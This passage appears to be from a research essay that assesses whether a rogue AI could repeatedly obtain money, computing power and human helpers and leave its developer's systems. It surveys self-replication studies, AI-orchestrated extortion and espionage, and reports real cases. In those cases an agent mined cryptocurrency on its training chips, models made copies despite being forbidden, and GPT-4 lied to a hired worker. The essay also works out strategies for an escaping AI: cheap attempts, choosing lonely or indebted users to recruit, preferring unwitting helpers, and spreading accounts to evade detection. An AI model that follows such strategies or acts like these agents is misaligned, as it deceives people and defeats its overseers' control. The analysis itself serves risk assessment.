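An attacker can also go broke while following a profitable strategy. Suppose each attempt costs $20, one in 1,000 succeeds, and a success pays enough to make the strategy profitable in the long run. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of spending everything before the first success. After 500 failures, the attacker also has no good way to tell bad luck from a hopeless method. An AI starting with little money would face the same problem, and would do better to start with cheap attempts that pay small amounts fairly often.

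The scammers in the paper's title save effort in another way. Their first email takes almost no effort to send, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, so they tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune, which puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out before paying. A scammer who uses AI to handle the correspondence has less need of this filter. The cases in Anthropic's 2025 report include a romance scam bot.

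### Crime with AI agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on crimes committed with AI agents. People directed all of the campaigns below.

| Campaign | Scale of the search | Known successes | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, mid-2025 | Thousands of remote-access points scanned | At least 17 organisations in a month | Gave instructions and directed the operation |
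| Espionage, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Search for passwords and keys, 2025–26 | 1.8 million phone apps | Several breaches | Set targets and reviewed stolen data |
| Break-in at a software supplier, 2025–26 | One supplier | Data from about 200 of its customers | Set targets and reviewed stolen data |

In the extortion campaign, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, threatening to publish their data unless they paid. Claude Code itself decided how to get into networks and which data to take, then used the victims' financial records to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. When its first attempts to hide its tools from security software failed, it tried other disguises. Anthropic published a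 mock-up of one of the agent's summaries, which includes a list of abandoned targets.

These figures count all victims, including any who didn't pay. Still, ransoms this large could cover the cost of many failed attempts. If each attempt cost $1,000 in computing and other expenses (again an invented figure), one payment of $75,000 in every 75 attempts would be enough to break even.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was after secrets, but its break-ins worked in much the same way as they would for theft. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. The group broke into "a handful" of about 30 targets, or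 roughly one in six if "a handful" means about five. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

By 2026 the searches had become far larger. One criminal used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and look for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Most of that criminal's confirmed breaches relied on what this search and a second one found. Another criminal took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software supplier through a single break-in at the supplier. AI agents did nearly all the work in that case. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

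In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but nobody had yet seen a large rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the agency had observed "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine free hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with human attackers working without such tools, the resulting agents search more thoroughly, cost less and learn immediately from their failures. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and the NCSC said that standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

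The marked rise fits Herley's account of scalable crime, because the attackers use no new weaknesses and try the known ones on more targets. But we can't tell from a marked rise alone how many attacks there were or how many succeeded.

It is less clear how well an AI would do with nobody directing it. The people in these campaigns chose the targets, checked the results and had somewhere to receive the money. They also had to trick Claude into helping, for example by saying the attacks were authorised security tests. An AI stealing on its own behalf would not need tricking, but it would have to notice its own false results, and Claude was bad at this in 2025.

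### Turning access into money

Herley points out that few programs produce cash directly. Criminals can steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit "mules", people who pass the money through their own accounts. If the bank can reverse the transfer, the theft fails, even if the attack on the victim's computer succeeded. An AI would face the same problem and might also have to recruit people.

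Banks and payment services commonly check their customers' identities and freeze accounts that look suspicious. A frozen account is worse for the agent than a failed attempt, because the agent can also lose money it made earlier. Financial firms also share data on suspected fraud, so if an agent reuses a name, a device or a bank account, one report can cause many later attempts to fail. Criminals already use AI to create false identities, so an agent could probably retry identity checks with new ones, using some resources each time.

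Cryptocurrency avoids some of these obstacles, which is presumably why the extortionist asked for Bitcoin. It would be especially convenient for an AI that can spend it on computing power without first converting it to ordinary money.

Competition also limits earnings, though more slowly. When many criminals use the same scalable attack, they flood the market with stolen goods and prices fall. Herley cites evidence that thieves were already collecting more passwords than they could use. An AI turning to crime in late 2026 would compete with everyone behind the autumn rise, many of whom would be using similar models to exploit the same weaknesses, while software makers issue fixes at a record rate. The sums in the 2025 ransom notes may therefore be a poor guide to what a later attacker could collect.

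### Score on the five conditions

| Condition | Honest earning | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Many targets | Yes | Yes, though fewer have both money and weak defences |
| The agent can afford to fail | Yes for small online jobs, no for a shop | Usually, if it starts with cheap attempts |
| Failures do not share a cause | Partly: a closed account ends several jobs at once | Partly: bans, software fixes and shared fraud data stop many attempts together |
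| Feedback improves the next try | Yes for quick sales, slowly for a business | Yes for break-ins, less so for whether a victim will pay |
| Defenders do not learn faster | Mostly yes, since customers are not opponents | Uncertain |

The last entry is uncertain because both sides now adapt quickly. Anthropic found that a group of Russian spies had set up agents to check whether security products detected their malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware and kept changing it until nothing detected it. This removes much of the benefit of a new detection rule, but it doesn't help an attacker whose target has already fixed the weakness.

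Getting money is therefore a largely repeatable step, with correlated failures as the main exception. For an agent running on its own machines, the chance that an attempt gets it stopped is probably small, since a lost account or a failed break-in rarely leads anyone to the machines. An agent still inside its developer's systems runs a larger risk, because a single complaint traced to the company could get it shut down. The chance of success per attempt is harder to judge. It has been high enough for crime to work on a large scale when a person was in charge. For an AI earning money alone, the Opus test is compatible with anything from no chance to a fair one.

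## Getting computing power and running copies

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that an AI model's weights can be copied easily and exactly. Running the copy is harder because it needs expensive chips that belong to somebody else.

### What a copy needs

A running copy needs its weights, suitable chips with enough memory to hold them, software, electricity, and continued access through an account or some other means. One piece of software loads the weights and produces text, and another lets the model use tools. Electricity comes with the machine. Access is probably the easiest part for an opponent to take away.

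Memory usually determines which machines can run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. At two bytes each, a common format, they would take up 5,600 GB. The developer, Moonshot AI, releases most of them in a compressed form, which reduces the total to 1,560 GB. A user calculates the hardware requirements in notes on the model's page. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, so six would just hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and servers usually have eight chips, so eight is the practical minimum. With the older B200, it takes 16. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service, which has to answer many customers at once. One loaded set of weights can also serve several agents, so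 an AI wouldn't need another eight chips for each extra agent.

On Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, the still older H200 chip cost an average of $4.37 an hour on 7 August 2026. Based on memory capacity alone, Kimi K3 would need 16 H200s, in two servers of eight, at a total of about $70 an hour. Only eight of the 40 listed chips were available that day, so nobody could have started a copy there.

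Smaller models need far less. The sizes below come from *Self-Hosting Guide* (Narahari, 2026), and the price for the smallest model comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 8 B300 or 16 B200 chips | About $1,700 (on 16 H200s) |
| GLM-5.2 | 756 GB | 8 H200 chips | About $840 |
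| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 156 GB | One gaming chip, if compressed further, plus ample ordinary memory | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | One A100 chip | $24–48 |

The $5,000 that Opus 4.7 received for its four-day earning test would run Kimi K3 for three days, or Qwen3.6-27B for at least 100 days. An AI with little money would have to choose between running a more capable model briefly and a weaker one for much longer.

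### Renting, stealing and borrowing

An AI agent that rents computing power can try many sellers. If one rejects its payment or closes its account, the agent loses a deposit and perhaps a false identity, then moves on to the next seller.

An agent that steals computing power has even more machines to choose from, but Air and colleagues note that only a small share of the servers reachable over the internet have chips suitable for running a large model. They think the main obstacle is probably finding one of these servers with a weakness. A failed break-in does little to set back an agent that is running somewhere else, and if the owner discovers a successful one later, the agent loses one copy.

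Borrowing means using the chips of the company where the agent already works. The chips and software are in place, and a request for more computing power may look routine. However, the agent has only one company to target, and if that company discovers the misuse, it can shut down the agent. This fits METR's conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible in early 2026, but large ones would not have survived a determined effort to shut them down.

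### Tests of self-replication

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues named this step "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an AI's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new difficulties. Researchers have since tested parts of it.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing a model on new machines and staying there. The main score is pass@10 (at least one success in ten attempts), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the families. Air and colleagues point out that agents attempted these tasks separately and never the whole sequence.

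If a model gets ten attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, it needs only a 7% chance of success per attempt to score 50%. An agent that had to complete four such tasks in a row, one from each area, would succeed 6% of the time with ten attempts at each task, but only about once in 50,000 times with a single attempt at each. A good RepliBench score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can complete a step it can't repeat.

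Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave each of 32 models ten attempts to set up a working copy of itself, and 11 models succeeded at least once. (One passage mentions thirty models, but the paper's table lists 32.) Two models, one with only 32 billion parameters, succeeded seven times. With so few trials, their true success rates could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

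The agents began with rather poor plans. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B started with three vague steps, the last of which was little more than replicating itself on the new machine. It worked out the details by looking around and correcting errors, and finished after 32 rounds of thinking and acting. Pan and colleagues take such runs as evidence that the models can plan. Trial and error explains the runs at least as well, since a wrong command only delayed the agent.

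The main criticism of the study is that the researchers supplied too much. The instructions gave the agents login details for the new machine, which was a container (a walled-off part) on the same physical server and already had a suitable chip. The agents did not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an online post about the team's earlier work, argued that the system had not technically met METR's threshold for autonomous replication, although it did copy its weights and software and adapt to errors.

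Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, gave an agent the address of a machine running a website with a deliberate flaw. The agent had to find the flaw and take control of the machine before copying a model onto it and getting the copy to answer questions.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
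| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. Leaving out refusals raises some of these figures substantially. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

Many of the failures came after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the machine in all 36 runs, but copied the weights in only eight and produced a working duplicate in two. Outside a laboratory, an agent that failed at this stage would already control the machine, so it could probably repeat the installation until somebody noticed. Air and colleagues estimate that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

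The copies could also attack further machines. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction and copied itself from a machine in Canada to machines in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But in repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, the second step of such a chain succeeded 9% of the time and the third 6%.

Copies can multiply even at these rates if each one can try many targets. If p is again the chance of success and d the stopping chance, a copy makes on average

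p / ((1 − p)d)

new copies before it is shut down. With p at 6%, this is 1.3 if d is 5%, so the population tends to grow. If d is 10%, it is 0.6 and the population dies out. Growth begins at the point where a copy's chance of ever succeeding (P in the earlier formula) passes 50%. Defenders could therefore stop the spread without blocking every attempt, provided they shut down enough copies after failures.

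These rates would be lower against real companies, because each test machine had one easy flaw, no further defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic, though one considered the speed of improvement new.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and ran it on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. In 15 week-long runs, it copied itself to an average of 62% of the machines. It needed only an open-weight model that fits on one chip, which it ran on machines it had taken over.

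*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic (2026), looked at cheap home devices such as TV boxes. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Models small enough to run on the devices could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected models of this size to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the historical rate.

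Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But the devices let in anyone who connected, so Anthropic's researchers treat the result as an upper bound. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This seriously weakens a claim of self-replication, because a model that has to stay on a large server still depends on whoever runs the server.

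### Computing power inside a company

An agent deployed inside a company may not need to break into anything to run more copies of itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put each model in charge of a simulated online service that ran on copies of that model. When too many requests came in, the sensible response was to start a few more. Claude Sonnet 4 started two per trial on average and never exceeded what the task needed. Qwen2.5-72B started between six and seven on average and exceeded the need in all ten trials. Across the whole study, more than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies.

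Much of this may be plain wastefulness. In another version of the test, the instructions forbade the agent to use the company's computing resources but still asked it to deal with the overload. Of four models, Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, and one version of Qwen3-32B did so in nine. The other two mostly obeyed, with o4-mini making copies in two trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in none, down from ten. A company that watches only for break-ins could miss this kind of growth, because the agent is using powers it is supposed to have.

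*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a real case of borrowing computing power, involving ROME, an experimental agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers where ROME was training. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. ROME's developers at first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder.

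The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with the training records and found that the alerts coincided with ROME using tools and running code. The agent had diverted chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. It had also connected to an outside address in a way that can bypass a firewall. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

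The developers call this a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. In describing the incident, they don't say how much cryptocurrency ROME mined or who would have received it. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI set out to make money, but quite good evidence that an agent can use its developer's chips for another purpose without being told to.

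The ROME incident also bears on the chance of stopping an AI. The first alert did not end the behaviour, because the team was looking for a human culprit. Once the developers found the cause, they created examples of safe behaviour for further training, much as Cotra's fictional Magma retrains Alex. The firewall did flag the activity, but ROME had apparently done little to hide it, and an agent that wanted to keep the chips would have needed to be more careful.

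### Small footholds and large clusters

A thousand hacked devices are much less useful than a data centre with the same total memory. Anthropic's researchers bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each and spread a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Saxton reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a page of 500 tokens would take 21 minutes. Kimi K3, a model about 100 times as large, can write a page that long in about four seconds on a server with current Nvidia chips.

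The difference is largely because a model produces text one token at a time, and the calculation for each token has to pass through every layer of the model before the next can begin. Chips in one server exchange data over very fast links, while devices in different homes have only the internet.

An AI that tried to run Kimi K3 on hacked devices with 4 GB of memory each would need 390 of them just to hold the weights. If passing the work from one device to the next took 20 milliseconds (an invented but fairly generous figure), each token would take almost eight seconds. If each device were reachable 99% of the time, all 390 would be reachable at once only 2% of the time. Spare devices would help when some were unreachable. The AI could process several texts at the same time, but this wouldn't make any one of them faster.

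The alternative is to run a separate small model on each device. Saxton tried this with a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home. The model was told it could control three devices, but it switched on a garage light that was not on the list. Many copies of a weak model might still find the few easy targets among a million. They would do poorly on hard problems, where *CurveShift* found that extra attempts are a weak substitute for a better model.

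Guan and colleagues' worm combined the two approaches. Machines with suitable chips ran the model, and weaker machines sent requests to it. The weaker machines gave the worm more places to attack from, but the number of suitable chips limited how much reasoning it could do.

Small footholds have the advantage that nobody can switch them all off at once. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of copies spread across them to double in days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody fixed them. But Hintze notes that perfect copies cannot evolve, so a defence that works against one may well work against all of them.

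### Policing the sale of computing power

People disagree about how far an AI could grow in this way. One view is that crime is hard to stop, because victims are scattered and many have weak defences, but that sales of computing power are easy to police. The best chips are scarce and sit in large data centres, and customers need an account and a way to pay. Hintze argues that a large language model could hardly spread in secret at present because of its size, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

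The prices above support this view for large purchases. A thousand separate installations of Kimi K3, at 16 H200 chips each, would cost about $1.7 million a day. Few customers spend that much, and a seller would have good reason to find out who they are.

Others doubt that sellers could tell a rogue AI from an ordinary customer. Renting eight chips to run GLM-5.2 costs $35 an hour, which a small start-up might easily spend. Air and colleagues make a similar point about detection, noting that moving large model files and running models on rented chips are routine in the industry. An AI could also buy through a person or a company, or pay for access to somebody else's model instead of getting chips, as Bollinger and colleagues suggest. Rules for sellers also have no effect on stolen machines.

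Whether checks on customers could stop an AI from getting computing power depends mainly on how much it needs. If it could do serious harm with a few dozen copies, the checks would probably come too late, because the first purchases are small and there are many sellers. If it needed tens of thousands of chips, it would have to place large orders or split them among a great many accounts.

Splitting the orders works well if the closure of one account doesn't make the others more likely to be closed. If each of 1,000 accounts had a 1% chance of being closed each month, the AI would lose about ten a month and could replace them. But if the accounts had something in common, such as a source of payment or a pattern of use, and sellers shared information, one suspicious account could expose hundreds. So policing seems feasible against a large rogue operation, but only if sellers share information,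 and it would do little against a small one.

### Score on the five conditions

| Condition | Rented | Stolen | Borrowed inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets | Yes for a few servers, no for a very large cluster | Many devices, but few with suitable chips | No |
| The agent can afford to fail | Yes, if it has money for another deposit | Yes, if it also runs elsewhere | Rarely, since the company can shut it down |
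| Failures do not share a cause | Partly: accounts may share an identity or a source of payment | Partly: one software fix can protect many machines | No: the same security team handles them all |
| Feedback improves the next try | Yes | Yes: the copy either answers or doesn't | Only partly: the agent may not know that somebody has noticed |
| Defenders do not learn faster | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not, once they know that the agent is responsible |

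For an agent already running outside its developer's systems, starting another copy is a repeatable step because the agent has many places to try and can see immediately whether an attempt worked. Inside a company, the chance that an attempt gets the agent stopped is much higher, although ROME's case shows that it can be well below 100% while people misread the alerts. Building a large cluster is harder to repeat, even from outside, because the agent needs hundreds of accounts or machines to stay open at the same time, and each one gives defenders another chance to discover the rest.

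## Recruiting human helpers

An AI with money and computing power still couldn't do physical work, show a passport or enter a server room, but people could do these things for it. An AI that can hold many conversations at once could ask a great many people for help. Recruiting a helper is easy to repeat when almost anyone could do the task, but becomes harder as the number of suitable people falls.

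### What an AI would need people for

An AI would most obviously need human helpers for physical work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent that hires people gains their abilities, such as driving a car, moving objects or meeting somebody in person. A helper could plug in a server or collect a parcel of chips.

An AI may also need somebody's legal identity, because banks, landlords and employers deal with people or registered companies. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, formally employs them. An agent without a company behind it would have to find a person to sign contracts for it.

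Access means a password, a key or the authority to approve a change. Political support means people who argue or decide against shutting the AI down, like Agent-5's admirers in *AI 2027*. Almost any adult can do physical work or sign a lease, but only a few people have any given kind of access. Political support adds up across people, so an AI could benefit from a million mild supporters even if none of them would break a rule for it.

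### Three kinds of helper

- Paid workers who do not know whom they serve. They do an ordinary job for an ordinary fee.
- People whom the AI deceives. They would refuse if they knew the truth, for example that the colleague asking for a password is an AI.
- Willing supporters, who know that they are helping an AI and want to.

A supporter may do things that nobody would do for a $25 fee, but can also tell the police much more than a paid worker, who knows only the job.

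Some people have already taken a model's side without any sign that it tried to recruit them. In 2022 Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had publicly argued that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had put it in touch with a lawyer. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. In both cases, people pressed a company to treat a model differently, though wanting to keep a favourite chatbot is far from helping it escape.

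### One person in 100,000

Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people use AI chatbots and that one in 100,000 of them would knowingly help an AI do something its developer forbids. There would be 10,000 willing helpers.

The figure of a billion users doesn't account for how the AI would reach them. They are customers of the companies that run the chatbots, so an escaped copy would start with no users. A model still running at one of these companies could reach that company's users, but the company can search its records. Once the company notices one conversation in which the model asks for forbidden help, it can search all the others for the same request.

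It also leaves out the refusals. At this rate, the AI would receive about 100,000 refusals for every helper it recruited. If one refusal in 1,000 led to a report, the AI would be reported about 100 times for each helper, and about a million times in recruiting all 10,000. Most of the helpers would also be no use for any particular purpose. If one in 1,000 had access to something the AI needed, only ten would be useful, and the AI would not know which ones.

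An AI could greatly improve its chance of recruiting someone by choosing whom to ask. People tell chatbots about their debts, loneliness and quarrels with employers, which could help an AI identify candidates. It could also begin with small, harmless requests to see who agrees. Suppose one person in 100 in the selected group would agree to help, and one refusal in 1,000 ends all further attempts. The chance of ever recruiting someone is then 91%, compared with 1% if the AI asks people at random.

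### From changing opinions to getting help

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how well AI persuades people, covering 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model, but where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

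Two further studies measured participants' actions as well as their opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders hold 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most conversations were about British policy issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had prepared for weeks and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the last experiment, AI competed against professional fundraisers to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

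In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The table shows the effects found in both studies, in percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

| Outcome | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, straight afterwards | 12.9 | 7.3 |
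| Agreement, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated | 21.3 | 6.6 |
| Signing a petition, first experiment | 12.8 | – |
| Signing a petition, second experiment | 19.7 | – |

None of the 275 people who argued with participants about policy in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the debaters.

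The results in the second row would be a problem for an AI that needed a helper for months. Most of the effect on opinions had faded by then, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. However, an AI could keep talking to the person, and a study of a single conversation does not test that.

How much an approach changes people's opinions is also a poor predictor of whether it gets them to act. In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The approaches changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. So an AI looking for helpers would probably do better to find people who already sympathise with it than to convert opponents.

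An AI would not need to be very clever about how it asked. The worst of eight strategies raised signing by 16 percentage points and the best by 24. The researchers suspect that getting people to talk at all is harder, and their participants were paid to have the conversation. Giving a signature or a few pence is also a tiny favour compared with lending an AI one's bank account, let alone stealing from an employer. None of these experiments asked participants to risk their job or their freedom, so they don't show how many people would agree to do so.

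### AI companions

Long relationships with an AI might achieve what a 14-minute conversation cannot. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

These figures are better evidence of how many young people AI companions reach than of how loyal those people are to them. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, and in most countries those with an AI companion most often rated it as middling. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, although Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. Nobody asked them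 whether they would do the AI a favour. Few people of this age hold a post that an AI would need, but they can sign petitions, run errands and open accounts, and some will hold such posts in ten years.

### Agents that hire people

The best-known case is a test from early 2023, which OpenAI described in its report on GPT-4. The team that later became METR had the model get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. If the worker had refused, there were many others on the site to ask. The researchers operated the website for the model, so the test examined its judgement more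 than its independence.

By 2026, agents could recruit people without a researcher as intermediary. At Andon Labs' café, according to Fortune, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People kept some control over the staff. When Luna, the AI boss at a San Francisco store, recommended dismissing an employee who was often late, humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

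RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly through software. By December it counted more than 787,000 profiles, though these may not all belong to active workers. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low, and paid a person to deliver more.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. About a third came in through software channels instead of the website. A person can also use these channels, so this doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, but the busiest account using them posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The median pay was $25 per worker.

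Some of the jobs match the needs above rather well:

- An account named "Clawdia" wanted somebody to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.
- Another, written from an agent's point of view, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body."
- One poster offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and received 35 applications.
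- One wanted an engineer to stand in for somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings, at $60 an hour.

Workers on RentAHuman could not tell whether a human or an AI was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every job posted through software. An AI hiring there would therefore not need to lie about being human the way GPT-4 did.

Jobs easily attracted applicants, with a median of 29 each, but very few of the places on offer were filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and was never paid. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. An AI that paid reliably might stand out from other employers on the platform.

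### Refusals that become reports

How much a refusal sets the agent back depends on what the person learns from the request. Somebody who scrolls past an advert for a parcel delivery has learnt nothing worth reporting. Even dubious jobs seem to carry little risk. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on another site, Freelancer.com, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts. They found that seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 jobs on RentAHuman with one false alarm, but the site didn't screen jobs this way. If it did, the agent would lose an account and some of its adverts, and could reword the rest.

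When an AI openly asks someone for help against its developer, that person learns something the developer, the police and journalists would all want to know. A single person who refuses and saves a copy of the conversation can start an investigation. A failed attempt to recruit a supporter is therefore much more likely to get the AI stopped than a failed attempt to hire a worker, and the risk is highest while the AI still runs on its developer's machines.

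Helpers who agree with the AI can also expose it, because they can change their minds, boast or get caught. If each supporter has a 1% chance per month of exposing the AI, a single supporter has an 11% chance of doing so within a year. With ten supporters, the chance that at least one does is 70%. Paid workers who don't know what they are helping with don't add to this risk in the same way, which is a good reason for an AI to prefer them.

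### A particular insider

Sometimes an AI would need help from a particular employee who has the necessary key or position. The 10,000 willing helpers in the example are then almost irrelevant. If 200 people at a company had the access an AI wanted, and each was as likely to help as everyone else, the chance that at least one of them would help would be 0.2%.

Suppose instead that insiders are 100 times as willing, so that one in 1,000 would agree. If refusals had no consequences, the AI could ask all 200 and would have an 18% chance of finding a helper. If each refusal had a 10% chance of ending the attempts, the AI's chance of finding a helper would be about 1%. The chance that a refusal ends the attempts may well be higher than 10%, since these employees know whom to tell and reporting it is partly their job. If the AI needs one named person, or two people whose joint approval the company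 requires, it has hardly any room for failure.

An AI that disguises its attempt to recruit someone may be able to try again if it fails. For example, an employee who refuses a routine-looking request for access may just ask for the correct form. The AI could also rehearse on strangers, or on a model told to imitate the employee, and work alongside the employee for months before asking for anything. But rehearsal helps only to the extent that the stand-in behaves like the employee, and the AI can't check that without making the real attempt.

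### Score on the five conditions

| Condition | Paid or deceived worker | Willing supporter | Particular insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets | Yes | Yes, but rare and hard to find | No |
| The agent can afford to fail | Yes: an ignored advert costs little | Only if few refusals lead to reports | Rarely, unless the request looks routine |
| Failures do not share a cause | Mostly, if it uses several websites | Partly: a company can search all its conversations at once | No: colleagues can warn each other |
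| Feedback improves the next try | Yes: the parcel arrives or it doesn't | Slowly: a promise may not last | Hardly: somebody who has reported the AI may keep chatting as before |
| Defenders do not learn faster | Mostly yes, while screening is weak | Uncertain | No: one report may be enough |

An agent outside its developer's systems can often choose tasks that any helper could do. For example, it could pay someone to rent a server in their own name. An agent that still needs a copy of its own weights has fewer potential helpers, because only a few employees could provide one.

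## Leaving the developer's systems

A company that develops a leading AI model normally keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents. An agent trying to copy its own weights must therefore get them from that company, where the same security team handles every attempt. If the team discovers an attempt, it can close the route, end the agent's run, retrain the model, or lock the weights away so that the model can't run and try again. This is why people usually call leaving the developer's systems a one-shot step.

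The incidents of 2026 fit only part of this description. In July, agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into another company after trying to get out for two months. Staff had noticed more than once during that time. But OpenAI's account does not mention any weights leaving the company. The number of tries an AI gets depends on whether leaving means reaching outside systems or copying its weights out.

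### Three events called escape

People use the word "escape" for at least three different events.

- Reaching the internet. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no connection to anything else. An agent may find a way round the restrictions, or somebody may have left a connection open.
- Acting on outside systems. The agent uses, changes or breaks into computers and accounts that belong to somebody else.
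- Copying the weights out, which is self-exfiltration.

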